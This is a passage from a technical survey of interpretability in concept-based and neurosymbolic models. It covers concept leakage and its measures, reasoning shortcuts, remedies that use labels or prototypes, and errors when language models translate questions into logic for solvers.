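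They therefore recommend limiting the number of concepts the formula may use for each class, and comparing models at an average of five. In most of their tests, the random layer was then clearly less accurate than their own method, which uses an object detector to check that a concept is visible in the picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the random layer reached 41.49% accuracy, compared with 73.15% for their method. The limit worked less well on the bird photographs, where one random layer still reached 68.91%, compared with 75.79% for their method and 53.51% for LF-CBM, an established system that takes its concepts from a language model.

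None of this proves that the concept scores in a trained model are meaningless. A classifier with carefully labelled concepts may well use them as intended. But its accuracy on the final task is not evidence that it does, since a classifier with meaningless concepts might have been just as accurate.

### Estimating leakage

Until recently researchers mostly inferred leakage from suspiciously good results. Two groups proposed direct measures in 2025. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores add about the answer for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

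leakage = H(answer | true concepts) − H(answer | true concepts and scores)

In the two-species example, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the leakage is 1 bit. For real models, both terms have to be estimated. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the concepts and scores together. The first classifier's average penalty for errors estimates the first term, and the second classifier's estimates the second. The penalty is higher for confident mistakes.

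The tests used artificial data in which the amount of leakage could be set. The estimates generally fell when the true leakage fell, but how reliably they did so depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave the most consistent results. Random forests, which also combine decision trees, often failed to respond to changes in the true leakage and frequently produced negative estimates, although information can't be negative. A weak classifier can miss leakage that a better one would find, so a low estimate may not mean that leakage is low. The tests did not include any real photographs or medical images.

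Parisini and colleagues score each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score is

[I(score; answer) − I(true concept; answer)] / H(answer)

with negative values set to zero. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the "has wings" unit in the two-species example would get the maximum. A second score does the same for pairs of concepts. To estimate mutual information, they look at each data point's three nearest neighbours. If photographs with similar scores tend to belong to the same species, the estimate is high. This technique becomes biased as the number of dimensions grows, which makes it unsuitable for comparing a yes-or-no concept with models that represent each concept by a long list of numbers. For those models they had to drop the comparison with the true concept.

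The two definitions can disagree. If the "black wings" score also carries the shape of the bill, and bill shape is itself on the list of concepts, Parisini and colleagues would count this as leakage. Makonnen and colleagues would not, because someone who knows all the true concepts learns nothing new from the score. Two scores could also reveal the species only when combined, which a measure that takes one concept at a time would miss.

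Both also have trouble with justified uncertainty. If leaves usually hide the wings of one bird species, a network's score of 0.6 for those wings may reflect justified uncertainty. But the score also carries information about the species, so it would count as leakage. Lockhart and colleagues considered this uncertainty useful and wanted to keep it while removing the rest of the leakage, but mutual information alone cannot separate the two.

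The best evidence for the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues comes from two checks. First, both scores were close to zero in models with hard concept scores and independent training, which by their definition should not leak, whereas an older measure was not. Second, for many models on five datasets, they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones and measured how far accuracy fell short of that of a predictor trained on true concepts from the start. The correlation between this shortfall and concepts-task leakage was 0.84 at best, 0.72 on the bird photographs and 0.49 on images of skin lesions, where leakage accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall. The scores seem good enough to compare two versions of a model, but not to certify that one is free of leakage.

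A model can get every concept right and still depend on extra information in its concept scores. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, changing only λ, the weight on concept errors. Both models got every concept and every answer right. When the true concepts replaced the soft scores, the first model performed as well as the reference predictor, but the second fell 67 percentage points short because its formula relied on the exact values of the scores and could not work with yes-or-no values.

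They also used the measures to look for causes of leakage. Leakage fell as λ rose, but levelled off above zero. It was worse when the scores could take any value than when they had to lie between 0 and 1. It was also higher in seven of nine comparisons when the formula was too simple for the task. If the answer depends on combinations of concepts and the formula can only add them up, training encodes the combinations in the scores. Simplifying the second half of the model to make it easier to read may therefore make the scores from the first half less faithful to their concepts.

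### The case for some leakage

The cause that has provoked the most argument is an incomplete list of concepts. A list is complete for a task if someone who knows all the concepts would learn nothing more about the answer from the photograph itself:

I(answer; photograph | concepts) ≈ 0

A concept list without "scales", for example, is incomplete for recognising reptiles. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from each of their datasets and found more leakage in 14 of 15 types of model. They recommend checking for completeness in advance by training flexible classifiers on the true concepts. If these classifiers perform poorly and no further concepts are available, Parisini and colleagues advise against using a concept-based model for the task.

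Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees, arguing in his 2026 paper that concept sets are usually incomplete and that this advice would rule out most practical uses. The standard bird task is an exception because its data were prepared so that each species has its own profile of attributes. In other tasks, experts rarely know every necessary concept in advance, and labelling them all is expensive. A model restricted to the labelled concepts will then be inaccurate, and people tend to value accuracy above interpretability. He therefore thinks designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it.

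He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the extra information supplies everything about the answer that the concepts leave out. The second, localization, is that each concept has its own part of the representation, separate from the extra information, so that a person can correct the concept without destroying the rest. In the cancer example, the tumour-grade score would contain only the grade, and the signs that the cancer had spread would be in a separate part of the representation.

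To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. During training, the program replaces all the predicted concepts with the true ones, runs the rest of the model, and penalises any error in the answer. The model learns to give good answers after a person corrects its concepts, using whatever else it has extracted from the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this penalty leads to sufficiency, but the proof assumes localization. His argument for localization is a conjecture that networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works, which here means using the corrected value where it stands rather than storing a second copy elsewhere.

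The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. It compared the leaky model with an independently trained model that had only the concepts. The leaky model had 22 concept units plus 500 unlabelled ones, which formed a side channel to a linear formula.

| | Concepts only | With 500 unlabelled units |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Concept AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |

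The leaky model was far more accurate and predicted the concepts almost as well. Correcting its concepts also improved it, and after several corrections it outperformed the other model with all 22 concepts corrected. Without the new training term, models of this kind barely benefited from corrections. Results were broadly similar on four other tasks, including one with only 9 of 85 animal attributes.

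To see what the formulas relied on, Espinosa Zarlenga also listed the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model and the concepts-only model shared 4.31 of the five. That is about as many as two concepts-only models with different random starting points shared (4.45). Without the new training term, the overlap was only 2.01. He asks why the leaky model isn't interpretable if the concepts-only model is.

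These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. He is also right that critics often call leaky models uninterpretable without saying what result would prove them wrong. The evidence that leakage is necessary is less clear. When Parisini and colleagues gave a classifier the true values of 22 bird attributes, it identified the species 83.6% of the time. If their selection of attributes is comparable, much of the gap between 47.61% and a good result comes from misread concepts rather than missing ones. Better concept detection might then recover some of the accuracy that the unlabelled units provide.

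### What a successful correction shows

A variation on the two-species example suggests that a model can respond well to corrections without having given a faithful explanation. In this version, the collection also includes a lizard, and the model has an additional, unlabelled unit that is 1 for the first bird species and 0 for the second. The formula outputs "lizard" if the wings score is low and otherwise uses the unlabelled unit to choose the species. Whenever the network overlooks a bird's wings, an expert can correct the score and will always get the right species. But for a bird of the first species, the display still shows only "has wings". This explains why the answer was not "lizard", but not why it was the first bird species rather than the second.

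One of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments points the same way. He took an ordinary network, picked 22 of its internal units and applied the new training term to them, without ever training them to predict the concepts. The network learned to respond to corrections. Without corrections, though, the units ranked photographs by their supposed concepts with an average AUC of 80.79%, well below the roughly 94% of the models above. He presents this as a sign that localization emerges without explicit training, and to some extent it does. But the result also means that a unit can respond properly when a person sets it to "black wings" even though its own value is a rather poor guide to whether the wings are black.

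Concept embedding models are a more troubling case. These models compute two lists of numbers for each concept, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. Correcting a concept switches the model from one list to the other. Both lists are computed from the photograph, so both can carry any amount of other information. Designers often make random corrections during training so that the models respond better to real ones. Parisini and colleagues found that on the bird task and one artificial task, the list for the correct value had become more informative about the answer than the list for the incorrect value. When an expert corrects a concept in such a model, accuracy may improve partly because the switch gives the model a better hint about the species. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons from the concept.

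For this reason Parisini and colleagues treat interventions as a one-sided test. If accuracy falls when a person supplies the true concepts, the model has leaked, but a rise in accuracy doesn't rule out leakage.

The overlap in the five largest weights is also inconclusive, because 500 unlabelled units with small weights could together outweigh five concepts with large ones. The accuracy figures suggest that the unlabelled units matter a good deal. The leaky model was right 73.31% of the time and the concepts-only model 47.61%, so on at least a quarter of the photographs the leaky model was right and the concepts-only model was wrong. Some of that difference may come from a formula better adapted to noisy scores, but most of it probably comes from the unlabelled units.

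Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but replies that they are still useful. He adds that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That last point seems mistaken. A model that passes only yes-or-no concepts to a fixed formula may confuse two species because it lacks the concept that separates them, but the concepts and the formula still fully explain how it gets from those concepts to its answer. They cannot explain the true species, but explaining the prediction does not require that.

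Of the four premises, benign leakage restores the one about meaning but weakens the one about coverage. If localization holds, the "black wings" score stands for black wings again, and the information that used to distort it reaches the answer through separate, unlabelled units. This is an improvement because a designer can measure what passes through those units more easily than information carried in the second decimal place of a score. The explanation satisfies the weaker form of the coverage premise if the display reports how much of the answer came from the unlabelled units. Concept accuracy and the response to corrections do not measure that share.

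### Corrections on unfamiliar data

All of these results concern test images from the same collections as the training images. Leakage does more damage when the test images differ from the training images. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied concept corrections under such shifts in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. In his defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga cites that work as evidence that the shifts can severely reduce how much a leaky model benefits from corrections. He considers the concern legitimate and does not try to rebut it.

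A likely reason is that correcting a concept leaves the leaked information in place. Suppose the unlabelled units have learned to associate a species with the sea behind it. If a bird of that species is photographed on a lawn, an expert can correct the wing colour and bill shape, but the units still respond to the grass and may keep the answer wrong. Because leaked information survives the correction, it is benign on familiar images but can cause errors on unfamiliar ones. In a model without leakage, the corrected concepts would determine the answer regardless of the background.

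One of the further tasks in the 2026 paper gave a hint of this even on familiar data. It had 717 types of scene and only about 20 images of each, and Espinosa Zarlenga switched off three-quarters of the unlabelled units at random during training to keep them from memorising the examples. Espinosa Zarlenga did not test in that paper whether the new training term keeps corrections effective after a change of hospital, camera or landscape. A network is most likely to misidentify concepts after such a change, so that is when an expert has most reason to correct them.

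## Right answers from wrongly learned symbols

A leaky score usually still tracks its concept roughly, but the symbols of a neurosymbolic predictor can be entirely wrong, because people usually train it on final answers alone. They expect the rules to force the network to read each symbol correctly. This seems reasonable for the digit adder, because a network that misreads digits will usually get sums wrong, and training will then correct it.

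*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of reading the inputs that fits the training answers as well as any model could but does not match the true concepts. Longer training cannot remove a shortcut, because no errors remain to correct.

### The exclusive-or swap

The smallest example uses the rule exclusive-or, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Each bit comes as a handwritten 0 or 1, and one network reads both images. There are only four ways it can do this consistently:

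| A 0 is read as | A 1 is read as | Correct answers | Correct symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The second row gets every answer right even though every symbol is wrong, because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ. Training on the answers therefore gives no reason to prefer the first row. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, searched this task exhaustively by computer and found exactly one shortcut, the swap.

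The swapped system satisfies every condition for a true explanation except meaning. The rule is fixed, it receives only the two symbols, and anyone can follow it. The system also passes the intervention test, since changing one symbol always changes the answer as the rule predicts. But a person who corrects one symbol can make a right answer wrong. Suppose the images show 1 and 0. The network reads them as 0 and 1, and the rule gives the right answer, 1. If someone notices the first mistake and changes that symbol to 1, the symbols are now 1 and 1, and the answer becomes 0.

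This isn't leakage. A flipped bit carries exactly as much information as the original, so both leakage measures from the previous section would be zero. Hard scores don't help either, because the symbols are already zeros and ones.

In this swap, the network has only exchanged two names, so a single labelled image would expose the mistake. But other shortcuts merge concepts that should be separate, and renaming cannot recover the difference.

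### Driving under a new rule

Marconato and colleagues' main example is of this kind. Their car may confuse pedestrians with red lights. Since the car must stop for either, a network that reports "red light" in both cases leads to the correct decision every time, even if its training data include every possible scene. Engineers might then reuse the network in an ambulance, with an extra rule that lets the ambulance ignore red lights in an emergency.

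| Scene | Symbol from the network | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, nobody on the road | red light | stops, correctly | goes, correctly |
| Pedestrian on the road, no red light | red light | stops, correctly | goes, wrongly |
| Neither | none | goes, correctly | goes, correctly |

The new rule is sensible and the network works exactly as before. The engineers could not have found the problem from the car's test results, because under the old rule the two readings of "red light" lead to the same action in every scene. They could have found it only by comparing the displayed reason, "stopped for a red light", with the picture.

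Something similar happens with real images in BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, the system behind the digit adder, on the actions alone. Its F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most true cases and raises few false alarms, was 71.4% for the actions and 39.4% for the concepts. For some actions, the network gave the same combination of symbols for every training scene. Its symbols then carry less information than the true concepts, which is the opposite of leakage, and the explanation for stopping is the same whatever is on the road.

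Under the traffic rules, many combinations of concepts lead to the same action, so a network can choose the right action even if it has learned the concepts wrongly. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found that 20 of the concepts can vary freely, which gives 1,048,576 combinations. Of these, 812,250 lead to "stop" and no other action. Many combinations are physically impossible, such as a light that is both red and green, but excluding these shrank the sets that share an action only by factors of 2.6 to 6.7. One concept, "follow", appears in the written rules but never changes the action, so a network could not learn what it means from any number of scenes labelled only with actions.

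### Four things that determine the number of shortcuts

Even when many combinations of symbols give the same answer, a shortcut may still be impossible, because the network has to read all its images consistently. For example, ten pairs of digits add up to 9. But if one network reads both digits and the training data include every pair, the pairs of identical digits determine how it must read each digit. Two 7s add up to 14, so the network must read a 7 as 7, and the same argument works for every other digit.

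Marconato and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a formula. Let *g* be the true concepts in an example, α a possible way for the network to turn true concepts into symbols, and β the rule. The number of readings that always give the right answer is then

number of α in *A* such that β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data

where *A* is the set of all readings the network could learn. The correct reading is always one of them, and the rest are shortcuts. The formula assumes that each image settles its concepts and that the concepts settle the answer. Three of the four causes they identify appear in it directly: the rules (β), the data (the range of *g*) and the architecture (*A*). The last is the training objective, which can impose further conditions on α.

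The number of perfect readings depends on the network's architecture. In the exclusive-or task, a network that reads each bit separately has two. A network that sees both images at once can let its reading of one depend on the other, so it can read each of the four pairs as either of the two pairs with the same answer. This makes 2⁴ = 16 perfect readings. With three bits and the rule "is the number of 1s odd?", each answer has four combinations, and Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, count 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 perfect readings for a network that sees all three images at once. A single network that reads the three bits one at a time has only the correct reading, because flipping all three bits would change the answer.

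Experiments by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues support this. They tested DeepProbLog, semantic loss (which penalises a network for outputs that violate the rules) and Logic Tensor Networks (which use a logic with degrees of truth). For each system they collected 30 nearly perfect models of the three-bit task, and every one had learned a shortcut. On digit addition, the share was between 82.9% and 100%. When they forced the systems to process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks. The training sets contained every combination, so missing data cannot explain these shortcuts.

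Reading each digit separately is no longer enough when the data lack some combinations of digits. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes a hypothetical adder that is given only the pairs 0 + 6 and 2 + 8. It can read both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5, and still get the correct sums of 6 and 10. A standard test, MNIST-EvenOdd, is a larger version of this example, with 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. In this test, all three systems processed the digits separately and scored between 85% and 99% on the sums but below 1% on the digits.

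**Training objective.** A designer can also require that a second network reconstruct the input from the symbols. Different inputs then need different symbols, which reduces the 65,536 readings of the three-bit task to 4! × 4! = 576, only one of which is correct. Labelling three of the four combinations behind each answer leaves 16 readings on its own, or just the correct one if the reconstruction requirement also applies. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of combinations, which doubles with every added bit.

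If training only penalises violations of the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop", a network can avoid every penalty by never reporting a pedestrian. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this as separate from assigning the wrong meaning to a symbol, because the network never learns the concept.

### Shortcuts as symmetries

It would be useful to know before training whether the rules and data allow only one meaning for each symbol. Takemura and colleagues treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem, where the task, as in a sudoku, is to fill in values without breaking a rule, but here every possible solution must be found. Their first example has images of the digits 0 to 3 and only two facts: the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the images of 1 and 2. If each kind of image must get a different digit, there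 are eight solutions, seven of which are shortcuts. One swaps 1 and 2, and another swaps 0 and 3.

Such an exchange is a symmetry, meaning a relabelling that turns every valid solution into another valid one. This suggests a quick test: swap each pair of symbols and see whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the meaning is unique and each symbol stands for a different concept, every swap must break a rule. But every swap can break a rule even when the meaning is not unique. Suppose the symbols are 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require the second image to be one step after the first and the third to be one step after the second, with 0 following 2. Every swap of two symbols breaks a rule, but shifting all three by one or two steps breaks none, so the test misses these two shortcuts.

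No shortcut test is likely to be both fast and reliable for all rules. Deciding whether the intended meaning is the only one is coNP-complete. This means roughly that a computer can quickly verify a shortcut once someone has found it, but a fast way to rule out shortcuts in every case would prove that P = NP, which few experts believe. Counting the shortcuts and finding the way to remove them with the least effort are also hard in general.

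These are worst cases, and ordinary tasks can be much easier. Takemura and colleagues ran a solver on eight tasks from rsbench, a suite that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024 to measure concept quality and shortcuts. The solver stopped after 10,000 solutions and never took much more than half a second. The counts below include only shortcuts that use each symbol exactly once.

| Task | Shortcuts found |
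|---|---|
| Two sets of digit sums (MNIST-Half, MNIST-Math) | 0 each |
| Exclusive-or | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 1 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes (Kandinsky) | 3,455 |
| Pairs of rendered objects (CLE4EVR) | 5,759 |
| Driving, real images (BDD-OIA) | at least 10,000 |
| Driving, synthetic images (SDD-OIA) | at least 10,000 |

For the last four tasks, they used between two and eight invented examples instead of the full training data. The full data might exclude some of these shortcuts. The zeros also depend on using each symbol only once. Without that condition, MNIST-Half has two shortcuts, one of which reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. It reads 2 + 3 as 3 + 2 and 2 + 4 as 3 + 3, which still give the correct sums of 5 and 6.

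If the rules leave several meanings open, a few well-chosen labels may be enough to identify the right one. With *k* shortcuts and *r* possible symbols, a person needs at least log(*k* + 1) / log(*r*) labels, rounded up. For the example with seven shortcuts and four symbols, this minimum is two, and two labels are enough. Labelling the image of 0 leaves two of the eight solutions, and then labelling the image of 1 leaves only the right one. On BDD-OIA, however, the repair program had to fix the meaning of all 21 concepts one by one, so the rules had done almost nothing to narrow down the meanings. On SDD-OIA, the program failed even after 100 steps.

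Xu found a flaw in the definition of symmetry behind this analysis. The definition applies the same relabelling to every concept, so it requires all concepts to share one list of values. Objects in CLE4EVR have colours, shapes, materials and sizes, and exchanging red and blue means nothing for shapes. When Xu padded the lists to equal length and applied the definition, 90.91% of the pairs of solutions appeared to be unrelated by symmetry. Giving each attribute its own relabelling reduced that figure to 0%. With the padded lists, which shapes counted as interchangeable also depended on their order in a settings file. Xu does not claim that the published shortcut counts are wrong, but the criticism shows that a conclusion about symmetry can depend on how someone encodes the task.

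Xu also compared the corrected theory with trained models that calculated sums and products of digits. Across ten training runs per task, the models reached a right answer from wrong digits 94 times, and every time the product was zero. If one digit is 0, misreading the other as 8 instead of 3 doesn't change the product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, the errors occurred with 7 instead. The networks were accurate and made these errors only occasionally, rather than systematically swapping digits. The theory also identified twelve other answers as ambiguous for these networks, but none of them produced such an error. An analysis of the rules can therefore show where wrong symbols could go unnoticed, but not whether training will produce them.

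### When the rules are learned too

In a concept bottleneck model the second half is also learned, so both halves can be wrong in ways that cancel out. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call this a joint reasoning shortcut. In their example, a model must determine whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. The model can learn to report 0 for an even digit and 1 for an odd one, and to subtract the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1 for the training pairs, all correct. For an even–odd pair, the subtraction gives −1, so the model fails.

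A model without concept labels has no names for its concepts until a person assigns them, so Bortolotti and colleagues use a more forgiving standard of correctness. They accept a model if each learned concept matches one true concept. The concepts can be in a different order and reversibly renamed, as long as the learned rules undo the renaming. The exclusive-or swap is harmless by this standard, because someone who looked at a few images would name the symbols the other way round and the rule would work as before. The swap misleads people only when the names are chosen in advance and everyone assumes they fit.

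Bortolotti and colleagues extend the counting formula to pairs of readings and rules. They prove, under assumptions like those above, that perfect training recovers both the concepts and the rules if only the intended pair fits the data. This condition is hard to meet in practice. In their experiments, remedies that work with fixed rules often failed, even when combined. Correct concepts also don't guarantee correct rules, because training tends to find a simpler rule that fits the combinations in the training data. A bottleneck model with carefully labelled attributes may therefore still have a formula that gives wrong answers for unfamiliar combinations.

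### Concept labels and additional tasks

The obvious remedy is to label the concepts. If people label every concept in every possible combination, only the correct reading survives, but that is the expense neurosymbolic systems were supposed to avoid. A few labels may achieve very little. On MNIST-EvenOdd, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues combined partial labels with two measures that need none: a penalty that encourages the network to use all ten symbols about equally often, and the redrawing requirement. The resulting F1 for the digits was:

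| | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Labels for some digits | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Labels and equal use | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| Labels, equal use and redrawing | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

What works for one system may therefore fail for another. Semantic loss did worst, probably because the additional neural layer it uses to predict the sum gives it more ways to compensate for wrong digits.

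Training on several tasks at once can be as effective as labelling. A reading that works for addition often fails for multiplication, so training on both leaves only readings that satisfy both rules. When the systems were trained on a few digit pairs, F1 for the digits was practically zero in all three with addition alone, between 38% and 78% with multiplication alone, and at least 98% with both. The ambulance's rule would serve the same purpose for the car if engineers included it in training from the start. However, it is difficult to find a second task that depends on the same concepts in a different way.

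On the real driving scenes, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 39.4% to 60.5%, but its action F1 fell from 71.4% to 68.2%. A network trained only on the concept labels reached a concept F1 of 60.3%, so much of the remaining error is probably ordinary difficulty in recognising the concepts, made worse by poor annotations for left turns. The drop in action F1 suggests that wrong symbols had been helping the model predict the actions.

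### Models that report their uncertainty

Another approach tries to make the model express uncertainty about a symbol's meaning, since the data may not determine it. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues introduced BEARS in 2024 as an ensemble, a group of networks that share one task. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes it as trained for diversity, so that its members interpret the symbols differently. If half of them label a figure on the road a pedestrian and half label it a red light, the average is 50% for each, which is a sign to the user that the answers in the training data never distinguished the two.

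A single network often cannot represent this uncertainty, because most systems give each concept an independent probability. If a pedestrian and a red light each have a probability of 50%, the car has a 25% chance of going (0.5 × 0.5), because neither may be present. To make stopping certain, the network must assign a probability of 100% to at least one of them, although the data favours neither.

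An ensemble like this identifies which concepts need labels and warns when an ambulance should be careful, but it doesn't teach the model what a pedestrian is. The warning depends on the networks learning different interpretations of the concepts. If they all learned the same wrong one, the user would see a wrong answer reported with high confidence.

### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia need far fewer labels. Their prototype networks turn each image into a list of numbers, *z*, that marks a point in an abstract space. The labelled examples of a concept *c* also become points, and their average is the prototype, *p*_c. The probability of a concept depends on how close the image lies to its prototype compared with the others:

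P(*c*) = exp(−‖*z* − *p*_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖*z* − *p*_c′‖²)

where the sum runs over all the competing concepts *c*′. Training still rewards correct answers, but it now moves each image in a way that also depends on its distance from the labelled examples. An image of an 8 that looks like the labelled 8 is therefore more likely to end up as an 8 than as some other digit that also gives the right sum.

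The table compares the concept F1 scores of prototypes, plain DeepProbLog, and a version of DeepProbLog first trained on the same labelled examples in the ordinary way. For the first two tasks, that version also trained on more than 150 altered copies of the examples. Kand-Logic is a test that uses patterns of coloured shapes.

| Task | Labelled images | DeepProbLog | With ordinary pretraining | With prototypes |
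|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 1 per concept | 4% | 55% | 96% |
| Kand-Logic | 1 per concept | 25% | 91% | 94% |
| BDD-OIA | 126 in total | 8% | 5% | 16% |

Prototypes clearly improved results on MNIST-EvenOdd, but on Kand-Logic they added only three points, and nearly all of the improvement came from the labelled examples and their copies. Kand-Logic's shapes and colours look much the same from picture to picture, so one example represents them well. F1 on Kand-Logic dropped from 94% to 65% when one concept had no example, and to 42% when two had none.

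In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) reran the prototype method with semantic loss ten times and got lower scores than Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported, with 83% instead of 98% on MNIST-EvenOdd and 82% instead of 92% on Kand-Logic. The standard deviation on MNIST-EvenOdd was about 20 points, because some runs still fell into shortcuts. Their own variant, which compares the prototypes with a stored list of valid solutions, was steadier on MNIST-EvenOdd, at 96%, but reached only 79% on Kand-Logic. When they removed the labelled examples in a test on small sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, F1 for judging whether a board was valid fell from 88% to 32%.

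Researchers continue to work on remedies that need less labelling. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses no concept labels and instead adds background knowledge about how the concepts relate, as a preference rather than a strict rule. Marconato and colleagues still describe finding an effective remedy without heavy labelling as an open problem in their 2026 overview of the field.

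### What the benchmarks leave open

Most of these successes come from small, closed worlds. Every image in MNIST-EvenOdd contains two of ten digits, so ten labelled images cover the whole vocabulary. The concept "pedestrian" is open-ended and includes a child behind a parked car, a person in a wheelchair and someone pushing a bicycle. A photograph of one may not resemble the others. The theoretical guarantee for prototypes assumes that all images of a concept lie closer to one prototype than to any other, which is plausible for red circles but much less so for people on a street.

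BDD-OIA comes closest to such conditions, although it still has a fixed list of 21 concepts. The evidence is weakest on this task. The improvement from 8% to 16% came with a standard deviation of 15 points, and Galván-López and colleagues left the task for future work. Absolute scores are also hard to compare between studies, since untreated DeepProbLog scored 39% in the study by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues and 8% in the one by Andolfi and Giunchiglia.

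The benchmarks also come with correct rules and true concept labels. Without those labels, nobody could have computed the concept scores, and the systems with the worst symbols would have looked excellent. A company that trains on answers alone has the same problem unless it labels a sample of concepts for testing. The solver's guarantees are also limited, because someone must write down all the symbols and constraints in advance. No such list exists to check when a language model writes new formal rules for each question.

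## Solvers and tools called by a language model

A language model can write formal rules for a question nobody anticipated and hand them to a program that applies them:

> question → language model → formulas or code → solver → result → language model → answer

The solver is the transparent component. It may be a theorem prover, a planner or a Python interpreter, and because it follows fixed rules, a person can check its work line by line. A person can also read the question, the formulas and the final answer, but cannot see how the language model got from the question to the formulas, or from the solver's result to the answer.

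### A valid derivation from the wrong premise

Suppose an office has the rule "only staff may enter", and someone asks whether Dana, a member of staff, may enter. The rule doesn't settle this, since it keeps out everyone else without promising that all staff can come in. In logic, it means that anyone who may enter is staff:

for every *x*: MayEnter(*x*) → Staff(*x*)

A language model that confuses "only staff" with "all staff" reverses the arrow:

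for every *x*: Staff(*x*) → MayEnter(*x*)

The solver uses the second formula and the fact that Dana is staff to derive that Dana may enter. The derivation is valid, but its conclusion is wrong for the question asked.

| Who wants to enter | "Only staff may enter" | "All staff may enter" |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, who is staff | cannot tell | yes |
| Ben, who is not staff | no | cannot tell |
| Someone the facts don't mention | cannot tell | cannot tell |

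Of the four premises, only the one about meaning fails here. The derivation is a faithful explanation of the result because it correctly shows which formulas produced it. It also shows the mistaken formula, which anyone who reads logic can compare with the office rule. That is easier than working out what a concept score responds to in a photograph. The solver cannot make this comparison because it receives only the formula.

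### What the systems of 2023 promised

In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) divided the work into problem formulation, symbolic reasoning and result interpretation. They described the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". When the solver rejected a formula, the system returned the error message to the language model for another try. This repairs formulas the solver cannot run, but it does not catch a mistranslation such as "all staff may enter", which the solver can run. To interpret results, they used fixed rules where they could and a language model elsewhere, for instance to turn a numbered list of vehicles into "the convertible is the oldest".

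*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) states more explicitly that the prover's guarantee applies only to the formulas, which have to capture everything relevant in the text. The formulas often left out facts that seemed too obvious to mention. One problem stated that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. The translation omitted that Harry is a person, so the prover returned "uncertain" when asked whether Harry gained knowledge. LINC translated each problem ten times and took the majority answer, which helps with occasional mistakes but not with those the model usually makes.

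In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) claim that their reasoning chain is guaranteed to explain the answer faithfully, because a solver produces the answer by executing the chain. They add in a footnote that they do not claim that the way the language model writes the chain is interpretable. They also note that a faithful chain can lead to a wrong answer.

One of their examples shows how much the footnote leaves out. The language model was asked whether a pear would sink in water. It wrote down the densities of both from memory as facts, and a logic program compared them. The comparison is exact, but the pear's density is no more reliable than if the model had asserted it without the program. The chains also mix English comments with code, and only the code runs. In the main experiments, nothing forced the comments to match the code, so someone who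 reads only the comments may be following a different argument from the one the solver executed.

### How often translations change the meaning

In *LogicSkills* (2026), language models translated sentences into logic correctly about 70% of the time. Of the 1,803 wrong translations, 50.2% (roughly 15% of all translations) were well formed, so a solver would have accepted them.

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, tested language models that translate scheduling problems and logic puzzles into constraints for a solver. In a sample of failures that they classified by hand, 95% of the semantic errors by one model, Qwen3, were incorrectly written constraints, such as a start time entered as an end time. The solver then found a plan that satisfied the wrong constraints and reported no error. In 15 of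 24 combinations of model and task, this method also gave fewer correct answers than letting the model solve the problem directly.

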